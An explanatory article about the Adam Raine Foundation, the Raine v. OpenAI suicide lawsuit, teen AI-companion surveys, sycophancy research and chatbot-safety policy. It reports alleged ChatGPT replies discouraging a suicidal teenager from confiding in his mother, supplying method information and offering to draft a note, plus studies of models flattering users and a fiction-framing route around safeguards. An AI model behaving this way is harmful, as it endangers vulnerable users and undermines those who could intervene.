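# The Adam Raine Foundation and its campaign on AI companion and chatbot safety

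## What is the Adam Raine Foundation, and what does it teach families?

The Adam Raine Foundation is a small nonprofit in Orange County, California, that warns teenagers and parents about AI companions. An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses as a friend, confidant or partner, whether or not its maker sold it for that purpose. Matthew and Maria Raine started the foundation in 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. It also offers money to lower-income families who have lost a teenager to suicide.

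Adam Raine loved basketball, Muay Thai, anime and manga, and in his last year he often finished a novel a week. He died on April 11, 2025. His parents had no idea that he was in crisis. Looking through his phone after his death, they came across long conversations in which he had confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, according to an NPR story that The Public's Radio carried. The Raines allege that those conversations led to his death and are suing OpenAI, which denies responsibility. (In the United States, anyone in a suicidal crisis can call, text or chat with the 988 lifeline at any hour.)

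ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot that some people also use as a companion. Adam first used it for schoolwork. In WSOC-TV's *'We found the chats'*, his father recalls that the family thought it was a study tool and was completely unaware of its dangers. Much of what the foundation tells other parents stems from that mistake.

### From a memorial to a warning

The Raines wanted to help other families but, they write on the Adam Raine Foundation's site, struggled at first to define a purpose. They settled on one after reading Adam's chats and concluding that he had "replaced virtually all human friendship and counsel" with an AI companion. The foundation's About Us page now lists two aims: to raise awareness of teenagers' emotional dependence on AI companions, and to advocate for better education and safeguards.

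In the mission statement on the home page, the founders also say they want to change the ability of AI systems to act as a friend or mentor, which is a demand on companies rather than a lesson for families. The page states as fact that the chatbot coached Adam toward his death, but this is his parents' allegation, and OpenAI contests it.

### What is on record

Holdings' *Adam Raine Foundation*, a commercial profile built on register data, lists the foundation as a 501(c)(3) public charity with a tax ruling from June 2025, two months after Adam's death. That status exempts a charity from federal income tax and lets donors deduct their gifts. The profile classifies the foundation under mental health and crisis intervention.

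The foundation's profile lists no officers and has no data from Form 990, the annual return in which American charities disclose their income, spending and leadership. These gaps may have an innocent explanation, since a charity files only after its fiscal year has closed, and one with small receipts can send a short electronic notice without financial detail. Still, the profile doesn't show how much the foundation has raised or how much of that has reached bereaved families.

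It is also unclear what programs the Adam Raine Foundation runs. According to a summary of its website, the foundation works on legislative change, digital safety education and services for families in need. The summary names no curriculum, workshop or school program, and doesn't say how many families the foundation has helped. It lists "Winter" and "Summer" support resources, but these appear beside entries for "Suites" and "Ocean View", so they are probably left over from a website template. Otherwise, the site has only Adam's story, a donation page, a sign-up for updates, and press items about the lawsuit and the Senate testimony. One post, The Adam Raine Foundation's *On with Kara Swisher* (2026), points readers to a podcast about the family.

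The foundation's documented teaching consists of a warning and its founders' public statements. They often make those statements as plaintiffs or witnesses, and an interview about a lawsuit is not a foundation program. Maria Raine also has a professional stake in the subject. In KFI AM 640's *CA Lawmakers Consider AI Regulations After Teen's Suicide* (2026), she says she was mortified "as a mother and as a therapist" that Adam's suicidal messages set off no alarm.

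### The argument against AI companionship

The parents made their case at some length to Darrow, in *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*, a television report from 2026. Put together with the foundation's own statements, it runs like this:

1. A chatbot's first-person speech, its simulated empathy and its constant agreement are design choices. A maker could leave them out.
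2. These features lead a teenager to treat software as a person.
3. The attachment then displaces the people who could help.
4. AI should therefore be a tool and not a friend.

Matthew Raine approves of what he calls "functional AI", such as AI for research, which he considers a good tool, but he calls AI companionship "a deception at its core". Maria Raine advises parents, "don't let your kids use it". She says children can start innocently and it can go downhill very quickly.

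These two positions are not quite consistent, since only his allows homework help. Hers follows more closely from what happened to Adam, because a family can keep the homework tool without the companion only if the two are separate products.

In *Why Your Teen Shouldn't Be Using AI Companions*, The Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity for teenagers and young adults, calls for a ban on AI companions for minors but distinguishes them from "task-based" tools that look things up or summarize text. Replika and Character.AI, which offer a persona to befriend, are fairly clearly companions, but ChatGPT fits both categories.

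California's chatbot law defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. The definition covers AI systems with human-like responses that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions, with exceptions for things like customer service bots and video game characters. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) says general-purpose chatbots can qualify, as many of them speak in the first person, use emotional language, remember earlier chats and flatter the user. It adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has advertised that ChatGPT can "act like a friend".

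Maria Raine's rule avoids the whole problem, but a parent who forbids chatbots outright is now asking a child to do without something most classmates have used. In the survey for Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), 67% of American children aged 9 to 17 had used an AI chatbot, and 85% of those who used any AI had used it for schoolwork.

### Are these features really choices?

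Most of these features are design choices. A homework tool doesn't need to say "I" or sound emotional. Memory is an even clearer example. Matthew Raine did not list it in that interview, but the Assembly committee's analysts do, and they note that after the Raines sued, OpenAI said parents would be able to turn it off on a linked teenager's account. If parents can turn memory off, OpenAI could have released the product without it.

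Researchers call a chatbot's constant agreement sycophancy, meaning a tendency to agree with and validate the user even when that does harm. It arises late in training, when developers adjust the model toward answers that human raters prefer. People tend to prefer answers that take their side, so the model learns to validate them without anyone having asked for it. Calling this a "design choice" is a little strong, but the term becomes more accurate once a company knows about the tendency and leaves it in place.

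*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 11 leading models explicitly endorsed what a user had done. On everyday requests for advice, the models did so on average 47% more often than human advisers. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. The voters had ruled against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

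A further test used 6,560 statements about harmful acts, including self-harm and deception. A typical model took a clear side on about 1,400 of them, and the endorsement rate among such replies was 47%. It therefore outright endorsed harmful conduct for roughly one statement in ten, which is still a lot for a product that teenagers consult about their lives.

A different figure from this research circulates in the policy debate. The Assembly committee's analysts, citing the version published in *Science* in March 2026, write that AI answers validated deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than people's answers did. That number probably describes affirmation in general, because the 2025 preprint reports a nearly identical figure, 50%, for endorsement of users' actions of every kind. The preprint's tests on wrongdoing also provide little basis for a "49% more than people" result.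 The Reddit set was built so that the human rate is zero, and for the harmful statements the preprint reports only the models' rate.

### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues also ran two randomized experiments, which makes their evidence the strongest available for any part of the Raines' argument. In one, 804 people read about a hypothetical quarrel in which most observers thought the user was wrong, then read either a sycophantic or a critical reply. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real quarrel of their own with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

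The sycophantic version made people rate themselves more in the right, by about two points on a seven-point scale in the hypothetical case and one point in the live one. It also made them less willing to apologize or otherwise mend things, by 1.45 and 0.49 points respectively. Yet they rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again, so a company that tunes its product to user satisfaction has little reason to make it less sycophantic.

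One detail is awkward for the parents' emphasis on first-person speech and fake empathy. In the hypothetical experiment the researchers also varied the style of the replies, making some human-like and others machine-like, and the effect of sycophancy held across both. A chatbot that never said "I" but still took the user's side every time might do much the same damage to judgment. (The experiments did not measure attachment, where a human manner could matter more.)

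The experiments show that a validating chatbot can shift someone's view of a quarrel, but they can't show what one does to a suicidal 16-year-old like Adam Raine. The researchers chose low-stakes conflicts to spare participants distress, and the live conversations lasted eight rounds, not months.

Teenagers may rarely mistake the software for a person. The committee's analysts quote a January 2026 paper by Fraser and colleagues on "artificial intimacy", which describes users who know, when they stop to think, that no person is there but still find the conversations meaningful. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, a quarter of the children who had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI said they sometimes felt it understood them better than most people do. Many of these children may already know that the chatbot is not human, so an on-screen reminder would not correct a false belief.

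### How many teenagers use AI companions?

The figure campaigners and reporters cite most is 72%, the share of surveyed teenagers who had used an AI companion at least once. It comes from an April and May 2025 survey of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), which reports the results, also found that 52% were regular users. Most teenagers still preferred human interaction, as Michigan Public's *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025) noted.

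The questionnaire described companions as "digital friends or characters" that a person can text or talk with at any time. That included ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them that way, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). It was not supposed to include ordinary homework help, but Michael Robb, who co-wrote the report, told Education Week (2025) that the percentage was so high he wondered whether some teenagers had confused the two. He thought the true figure was still likely to be "a lot of kids". The Assembly committee's analysts cite a lower estimate from Minnesota's attorney general, that roughly half of teenagers use companion chatbots and 11% do so daily.

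The 72% figure includes teenagers who tried Character.AI only once, so it is a poor measure of the dependence that worries the Raines. In the same survey, nearly one in three teenagers used chatbots for social interaction and relationships, including role-play. In the 2026 survey, 37% of the children who used AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it.

### Does it make them lonelier?

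The more useful survey is from March 2026, when the polling firm SSRS questioned 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. Of those who used AI daily, 54% said they felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Daily users were also more likely to say a month without AI would be hard (42%, compared with 20% of all users).

Common Sense Media warns against reading this as proof that chatbots isolate children. Lonely children may seek out AI for support, or heavy use may crowd out healthier ways of coping. A survey that questions each child once would show the same gap either way. Something else could also drive both, such as trouble making friends. Among AI users, 48% of those who found it hard to make friends had talked to AI about their feelings or problems, compared with 31% of those who found it easy. "Daily use" also covers any AI, including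 the summaries at the top of a search page, so the loneliness figures are not specific to AI companions.

Sorting cause from effect would take a study that follows the same children for months, or one that randomly assigns some children to use a chatbot less. Common Sense Media plans to repeat its survey with new groups of children, which will show national trends but not what happens to a particular child who starts confiding in a chatbot.

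If loneliness does come first, the Raines' worry still applies, because the children who rely on chatbots most would often be the ones who most need somebody to notice that they are lonely.

The evidence on whether AI companions displace human relationships is also mixed. Fraser and colleagues describe companions that mostly supplement those relationships and offer comfort during stress or loss, or when human support is hard to reach. They also warn that emotional reliance could crowd out human relationships, and that partners who never need anything back may give young users unrealistic expectations. Mitch Prinstein, chief of psychology strategy at the American Psychological Association, told senators in September 2025 that teenagers learn empathy and compromise from small conflicts, and that a chatbot designed to agree gives them no practice. In the 2026 survey, 73% of children said they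 would go first to an adult with a question about their health or body, while 12% chose a chatbot. Among daily AI users, 27% chose a chatbot.

In Adam's case, the claim that ChatGPT displaced human relationships rests on his parents' reading of the chats. Matthew Raine testified that ChatGPT discouraged his son from confiding in his family. Surveys cannot confirm or refute that, and it is part of the family's court dispute with OpenAI.

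### How far education can go

A foundation like this has plenty to do. In the 2026 survey, 44% of children said no parent or guardian had talked with them about using AI safely. Of the chatbot users who had seen something they felt was not OK or not meant for their age, only a third had told a trusted adult. Based on the Jed Foundation's guidance, a useful conversation might involve asking calm, open questions, looking at the chatbot together, and watching for signs such as withdrawal, poor sleep or talk of the chatbot as if it were a real person.

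But this kind of advice helps only parents who know there is something to look for. The Raines thought their son was using the chatbot as a study aid, even though one of them is a therapist. They do not think warning other families is enough. In the interview where Maria Raine told parents to keep their children off chatbots, Matthew Raine asked for "true governmental oversight" from the states and the federal government, and complained that it was not coming fast enough.

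## What does Raine v. OpenAI allege, and where does the case stand?

On August 26, 2025, four and a half months after Adam's death, the Raines sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court (case number CGC-25-628528). They want damages and a court order requiring changes to ChatGPT. As of December 2026, the case is still open and is now part of one proceeding with dozens of similar cases.

The defendants are OpenAI's nonprofit parent, two of its subsidiaries, Sam Altman, and up to 20 employees and investors whom Adam Raine's parents can't yet identify. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Watwe, 2025) listed the family's lawyers as the law firm Edelson PC and the Tech Justice Law Project, which brings cases against technology companies. When the family amended its complaint in October, only Edelson's lawyers appeared on it.

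Matthew and Maria Raine sue in their own names and as Adam's successors in interest, which lets them bring the claims he could have brought had he lived. The Adam Raine Foundation is not a party, and none of the relief they request in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* would go to it. The Raines could donate an award to the foundation, but the complaint does not commit them to do so.

### What must the parents prove?

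The original *Complaint* (2025) and the amended one list the same seven claims. The main ones are strict product liability (a maker's liability for harm from a defective product, even without proof of carelessness), negligence, and wrongful death (a civil claim by relatives who say that someone's fault caused a death). The legal tests below are the ones the family's lawyers plead.

| Claim | What the parents must show |
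|---|---|
| Strict product liability: design | ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use, or the dangers of its design outweighed the benefits |
| Strict product liability: warnings | OpenAI gave no adequate warning of dangers that it knew of, or could have known of from the science of the time |
| Negligence: design and warnings (two claims) | OpenAI owed its users reasonable care and did less than a reasonably careful company would have done |
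| Unfair competition | OpenAI's business practices were unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and cost Adam money |
| Wrongful death | OpenAI's wrongful acts or neglect caused Adam's death, and his parents lost his company and support |
| Survival action | Adam suffered losses before he died for which he could have sued |

On the product and negligence claims, the parents must also show that the defect or carelessness was a "substantial factor" in Adam's death, though not necessarily the only cause. This is probably the hardest part of the case, because courts have often treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the causal link between an earlier wrong and the death.

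The parents could win on strict liability even if OpenAI had been careful, but only if ChatGPT counts as a product. That is an extra hurdle because product law developed around physical goods. Their lawyers hedge a little by calling ChatGPT a "mass-market product and/or product-like software".

The claim under California's unfair competition law is closest to the parents' public campaign. In it, they ask for mandatory age verification, parental consent for minors, alerts to parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts, an automatic end to conversations about self-harm methods, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property, and the Raines plead the money spent on Adam's monthly ChatGPT Plus subscription as their loss.

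### From design to death, as the parents tell it

Adam's parents allege that OpenAI built GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model he used, to keep people talking, with a memory that was on by default, human-sounding empathy, sycophancy and constant offers to continue. OpenAI says its goal is not to hold people's attention, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). The parents say that by March 2025 Adam was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day with ChatGPT. That fits their claim about the design, but a boy in growing distress might also have come back more often to a less engaging product.

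According to Edelson PC, Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would unveil a new Gemini model on May 14, and moved GPT-4o's launch up to May 13, which cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week. When safety staff asked for more time to test the model for dangerous behavior, Altman allegedly overruled them. Much of this account comes from press reports and former employees.

Even if all of this is true, it doesn't quite show that more testing would have protected Adam. The team that later described the process as "squeezed" evaluates catastrophic risks, and it isn't obvious that with more weeks it would have examined how GPT-4o treats a suicidal teenager over several months.

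Better evidence comes from the technical report that OpenAI published with GPT-5, a later model. The parents' lawyers cite its scores for how well GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions, which were 100% on what appear to be single-prompt tests and 73.5% on conversations with several turns. These are different tests, so the gap does not measure the effect of conversation length alone. Still, it suggests that the perfect score was weak evidence of how GPT-4o would respond to someone using ChatGPT as Adam did.

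The parents also allege that OpenAI's systems tracked the crisis as it happened and nobody acted. They say the company's moderation software, which scores messages for dangerous content, flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16. No system ended a conversation or alerted his parents, although ChatGPT routinely refused requests for copyrighted text.

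The family's lawyers may have produced these scores themselves, since the family had the chats and OpenAI offers its moderation software to outside developers. Fortune (2025) reported the 377 figure the day after the suit began, before OpenAI would normally have had to hand over internal records. In that case, the scores show what OpenAI could have detected, but not necessarily what anyone there saw. The complaint also acknowledges that the last image Adam uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk, which reflects badly on the product but doesn't support the argument that OpenAI knew he was at risk.

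The parents allege that after Adam described a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT told him it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about his pain. They say that when he wrote that he wanted someone to find out and stop him, it urged him not to leave the sign that would have alerted them. They also allege that it gave him information about suicide methods and offered to help draft a note. If the quotations fairly reflect their context, these replies are stronger evidence on causation than anything about launch dates, because they bear directly on whether someone might have stepped in.

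### What did the amended complaint add?

Edelson PC filed the amended complaint on October 22, 2025. The main addition is a history of the rules that OpenAI writes for ChatGPT's behavior:

- In July 2022, OpenAI's guidelines told ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, with an answer such as "I can't answer that".
- On May 8, 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, a new rulebook called the Model Spec told it to give distressed users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources. It also told ChatGPT not to "change or quit the conversation".
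- On February 12, 2025, two months before Adam died, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and put it in a section about taking extra care in risky situations. The rules still said that ChatGPT must not encourage or enable self-harm.

If OpenAI chose to remove an existing protection to keep users engaged, knowing the danger, that is a much more serious fault than carelessly rushing a safety test. The parents call it "conscious disregard" for the safety of minors. In California this can amount to malice, which allows punitive damages, though a plaintiff must prove malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than more likely than not. The earlier protection also supports the design claim, since the parents can cite it as a safer alternative that OpenAI had already used.

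The 2022 guideline covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, which is narrower than the ban on any discussion of suicide that the parents take it to be. A teenager who writes that life feels meaningless is not obviously asking for such content, and a flat refusal may be a poor answer to someone who has just confided a suicidal thought. In a September 2025 open letter that the complaint cites, clinicians wanted ChatGPT to reply at once that it was not human and could not give the support needed, and to direct the person to someone who could.

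The complaint alleges in one place that OpenAI dropped the refusal rule in May 2024, and in another that it did so in February 2025. Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024. If OpenAI dropped the rule in May, he never had its protection, and the February change can explain at most his last two months. His parents point out that his use rose sharply after February, but so did his distress, and the timing alone can't show which caused the other.

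OpenAI has explained such failures differently. On the day the Raines sued, it published a post acknowledging that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. The parents cite this as an admission that OpenAI knew of a defect, but they also call it a distraction from the rule changes and say that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange. They can plead both theories, but a jury may want to know which one they think explains Adam's death.

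### How does OpenAI answer?

OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. Its lawyers called Adam's death a tragedy but wrote that a full reading of his chats shows ChatGPT did not cause it, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the same day, OpenAI said the original complaint had used selective portions of the chats that needed more context.

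OpenAI's answer relies heavily on Adam's history. The company says he told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. His parents don't seem to contest this, since their amended complaint quotes him saying that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. They argue that OpenAI should have foreseen users like him, and that ChatGPT made things worse. His history makes it harder to say how much ChatGPT contributed, but it does not rule out that ChatGPT was a substantial factor.

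OpenAI also says that Adam told ChatGPT he had found detailed information about suicide elsewhere, including from another AI service and a website. If so, information from ChatGPT may have made less difference. But the parents also say ChatGPT validated his plans and steered him away from his family, which a website with the same facts would not have done.

OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. His parents accept that it sometimes did, but say that it often did not, and that when it did mention help it kept the conversation going, as OpenAI's rules instructed. OpenAI also says Adam told ChatGPT that he had reached out to people around him and they had ignored him. OpenAI's account of what Adam told a chatbot while in crisis does not establish what anyone around him knew. His parents say ChatGPT itself discouraged him from confiding in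 his mother.

OpenAI also says Adam broke three rules in its terms of use, according to Gizmodo, citing an NBC News report: he used ChatGPT without a parent's permission, used it for suicide or self-harm, and bypassed its safety measures. Both sides say the conversations got around ChatGPT's safeguards, but they dispute who prompted this.

Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI's argument about permission looks especially weak because, by the parents' account, the company did not verify ages and ChatGPT's memory had stored Adam's age. The argument could still reduce any award, since California juries can lower damages in proportion to the harmed person's fault.

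### Two numbers that prove little

Adam's parents say ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam, who mentioned it 213 times. OpenAI says ChatGPT referred him to help more than 100 times.

These figures are compatible and may overlap. A message that names a suicide hotline mentions suicide, so some of OpenAI's referrals could be among the parents' 1,275 mentions. A plea to stay alive would also count as a mention, as would a reply that encouraged him to die, so the parents' count doesn't measure how many replies were harmful.

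The referral count leaves out when the referrals came, how prominent they were and what ChatGPT wrote next. A hundred referrals in the autumn would mean little if there were none on the worst nights in April. A referral followed by an invitation to keep talking is also quite different from one that ends the conversation.

Neither number can show whether Adam would have lived if ChatGPT had behaved differently. To judge that, someone would have to read the exchanges in order, alongside evidence about the rest of his life. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal. In a December 17, 2025 update to its statement, OpenAI wrote that the family had chosen to keep only a select portion of them sealed, and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision on what to make public.

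### The request for memorial footage

In September 2025, OpenAI sought evidence about Adam's life by asking the family for footage from his memorial services, a list of the people who attended, and a list of everyone who had supervised him in the previous five years. Edelson called the requests "despicable", and other bereaved parents also protested.

OpenAI has said publicly that it seeks only information relevant to the case, without mentioning the memorial. The relevance may be that the parents claim damages for the loss of Adam's companionship and say ChatGPT displaced his human relationships, so people who knew him are potential witnesses. That would partly justify asking for names, but it is harder to see why OpenAI needed footage of mourners.

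### One case among 33

In November 2025, seven other sets of plaintiffs asked for a coordinated proceeding, in which one California judge handles similar lawsuits from several counties. The lawsuits remain separate, unlike in a class action. The Tech Justice Law Project, which had helped bring the Raines' suit, was one of the firms that made the request, but the Raines opposed it. Another plaintiff, First County Bank, also opposed it, while OpenAI supported it.

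Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request after a hearing on January 30, 2026. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) paused the cases until a coordination judge took over. The Raines may have objected to avoid delay, since theirs was the oldest suit in the original request and OpenAI had already filed a motion to pause proceedings.

Reports differ on how many cases were coordinated. The request covered eight, including the Raines', and four more joined before the hearing, so the order lists 12. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports 13. The extra case is probably Taylor Rose Knowlton's, which the lawyers included in their updated list but the judge left out for lack of proper notice. The proceeding is now called ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, JCCP 5431. According to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, its cases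 came from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego counties and concern GPT-4o.

Coordination lets the families share the cost of obtaining OpenAI's records and avoid conflicting rulings, but it means the Raines no longer control the pace of their own case. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it expected more suits to join and the court then to choose lead counsel for the plaintiffs. Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lead counsel in August 2026. By December 1, the proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

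Some of the legal questions apply to any chatbot maker, which can argue that the First Amendment protects its product's words or that it is immune under Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Section 230 seems a poor fit because ChatGPT wrote the disputed replies itself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech at an early stage of a suit over another teenager's death, but that ruling does not bind a California court. The lawyers who asked for coordination acknowledged that appellate courts had given little guidance on harm from chatbots. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on December 1, 2026, describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

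### States are suing too

Private plaintiffs continue to file new suits. On October 16, 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three, including one by the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon.

That same week, the attorneys general of eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) announced suits against OpenAI. They filed separately, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the complaints share large identical passages and the same outside counsel. Many of the accusations resemble those that states had made against Meta, which settled in August. The Florida Attorney General has also sued and wants to hold Altman personally liable.

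A state can have an easier case to prove than the Raines. Florida, for instance, is suing partly under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. Under such a law, a state can often win by showing that a company misled consumers or treated them unfairly, without proving what caused a teenager's death.

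## What did the Raines ask of Congress and OpenAI, and what followed?

Matthew Raine testified before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism on September 16, 2025, three weeks after he and his wife sued OpenAI. *US Senate Hearing On ‘Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots’* (Lima-Strong, 2025) lists four other witnesses. Megan Garcia and a woman identified only as Jane Doe spoke as mothers, Robbie Torney for Common Sense Media, and Mitch Prinstein for the American Psychological Association.

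The title page of Raine's *Written Testimony* (2025) describes him as Adam's father and co-founder of the Adam Raine Foundation, but he and Maria Raine made their one formal request "as Adam's parents". They said OpenAI and Sam Altman must guarantee to families that ChatGPT is safe or pull GPT-4o from the market that day.

No chatbot maker could honestly give that guarantee, so in practice the Raines were asking OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4o. OpenAI had already replaced it as ChatGPT's default model in August, but after complaints restored it for paying subscribers, as Adam had been.

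Raine testified that, by Altman's estimate, 1,500 people a week could be talking explicitly about suicide with ChatGPT before killing themselves, and that OpenAI knows who they are. Altman had made this rough estimate in an interview, reasoning that about 15,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week and about a tenth of the world uses ChatGPT. His calculation doesn't identify any of these people or show how many of them ever mentioned suicide to the chatbot.

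### The fuller demands

Senators Cory Booker and Adam Schiff followed up with written questions. Raine, in *Questions for the Record*, answered in October 2025 and asked for much more than he had at the hearing:

- no conversations about self-harm between minors and ChatGPT
- safety testing required by law
- transparency, so that a company cannot use fine print to hide evidence of harm to children
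- real penalties for companies that endanger children
- testimony from Altman on what OpenAI knew, and on whether he believes GPT-4o is safe

The demand for testing matters partly because outsiders cannot easily run their own tests. In *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney*, Torney (2025) told Senator Chris Coons that the platforms' terms of service create significant legal uncertainty for independent testers.

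Despite having co-founded an awareness charity, Raine also wrote to Schiff that "a simple public awareness campaign" could not solve the problem, and that shifting responsibility to parents was offensive and ineffective. This view probably explains why the parents put so much effort into legislation.

### Should a chatbot end a conversation about self-harm?

Raine's answer to Booker allows no exceptions. He sees no benefit in letting such a conversation continue, and says it comes at the expense of people who could intervene. His answer to Schiff is a little softer. He complains that ChatGPT often talked with Adam about suicide at length without giving a hotline number, redirecting him to a professional or ending the chat, which suggests that Raine might have found a prompt referral acceptable.

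The main argument against simply ending the conversation is that a teenager who types such a message may be telling someone for the first time. If the chatbot stops responding, the teenager may feel rejected, disguise the next message as fiction, or move to a product with weaker safeguards. Clinicians don't avoid the subject. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (2014), a review of 13 studies by Dazzi and colleagues, found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people asked about suicide.

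But in those studies, people asked the questions as part of research or care, and they had some way to follow up on a worrying answer. ChatGPT can't sit with anyone or take them to a hospital. The Raines allege harm from a chatbot that kept talking for months.

In the open letter that the Raines' complaint cites, clinicians favor an immediate referral to a person who can help, which falls between a bare refusal and an open-ended talk. That seems better than either, as long as the chatbot doesn't then carry on as a confidant. Whether teenagers would act on the referral is much less clear.

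OpenAI's stated policy has moved toward Raine's position. On the day of the hearing, Altman wrote that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide or self-harm with users under 18, even in creative writing. This would close the loophole Raine described to Schiff, in which Adam said he was building a character and ChatGPT resumed giving instructions.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, argues that large penalties give companies, including small developers, an incentive to restrict access. A company might then block a student's essay on a novel about suicide along with the conversations lawmakers meant to prevent.

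### Should it alert parents?

An alert might have given the Raines a chance to step in. Garcia made a similar point to senators about her son Sewell. She told them that Character.AI had no mechanism to notify an adult, according to testimony quoted by The Public's Radio.

When Booker asked how a notification system should work, Raine did not propose one. He said only that OpenAI's systems had flagged Adam's chats and that the company never reached out. His answer leaves open how serious the danger must be before a notification is sent, who reviews the software's flags, and how much of the conversation a parent can read.

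Therapists face a similar problem. They generally keep what a teenager tells them private, because teenagers say less if they expect their parents to hear about it, but they break confidentiality when they see a serious danger to life. By that standard, a chatbot company should alert someone about a suicide plan but not about every sad message. A therapist can also ask whether the teenager is safe at home. Some teenagers are suicidal because a parent abuses them, or because they fear how their parents would react to learning that their child is gay, and an alert could put them in more danger. Letting families choose another trusted adult to receive alerts would help some of these teenagers, though a controlling parent could refuse.

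Users also lose some privacy before any alert goes out, because the company must first work out who is a minor. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) quotes EFF's Joe Mullin, who expects services to rely on identity documents, face scans or analysis of what users do online. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) objects to lawmakers imposing a single approach on parents who may want different ones.

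OpenAI has too many users for staff to closely review every conversation that suggests a risk of suicide. In October 2025, the company estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people of all ages. Software therefore has to flag conversations for staff to review, and it will miss some teenagers and raise false alarms about others.

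Even so, alerting a parent to an acute danger seems to fit the way most clinicians work better than a rule of silence would. It is harder to decide what to do when the parent is the source of the danger.

### What did OpenAI change?

OpenAI has made several of the changes that the family wanted, but it has tied few of them to Adam's death.

| Date | Change | Connection to the Raines |
|---|---|---|
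| August 26, 2025 | OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations | Direct: the company told reporters this when they asked about the suit |
| September 29, 2025 | Parental controls and alerts | OpenAI promised controls on the day the Raines sued, citing "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming Adam |
| January 20, 2026 | Age prediction, which applies teen settings to accounts that seem to belong to minors | Altman described the plan on the day of the hearing, but did not credit the family |
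| February 13, 2026 | Retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT | OpenAI cited low use: only 0.1% of users still chose it each day |
| August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger guardrails and parental controls | It came a year after the suit |

Given the timing, the lawsuit probably sped up the parental controls. But OpenAI said in early September 2025 that it was already working on them, and other families, reporters and regulators were also pressing the company. The Raines had also asked OpenAI to retire GPT-4o, which it did five months later for a commercial reason.

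The parental controls let a parent link to a teenager's account, set quiet hours, and turn off features such as memory and voice. The teenager has to accept the link and can later undo it, but the parent is notified if they do. If software detects a possible risk of self-harm, trained staff review the case and can alert the parent without sharing the transcript.

These controls apply only to linked accounts. In his answer to Booker, Raine cited the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler, who got around them within minutes. The controls would also have done little for the Raines, who saw no reason to supervise a study aid. Age prediction helps in such cases because it needs no action from a parent, but it can't supply a parent's phone number.

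GPT-4o's replacement, GPT-5, did worse in one safety test. In October 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent both models the same 120 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. It judged 53% of GPT-5's answers harmful, compared with 43% of GPT-4o's. The group used OpenAI's developer interface, so it did not test the protections that ChatGPT adds for teenagers.

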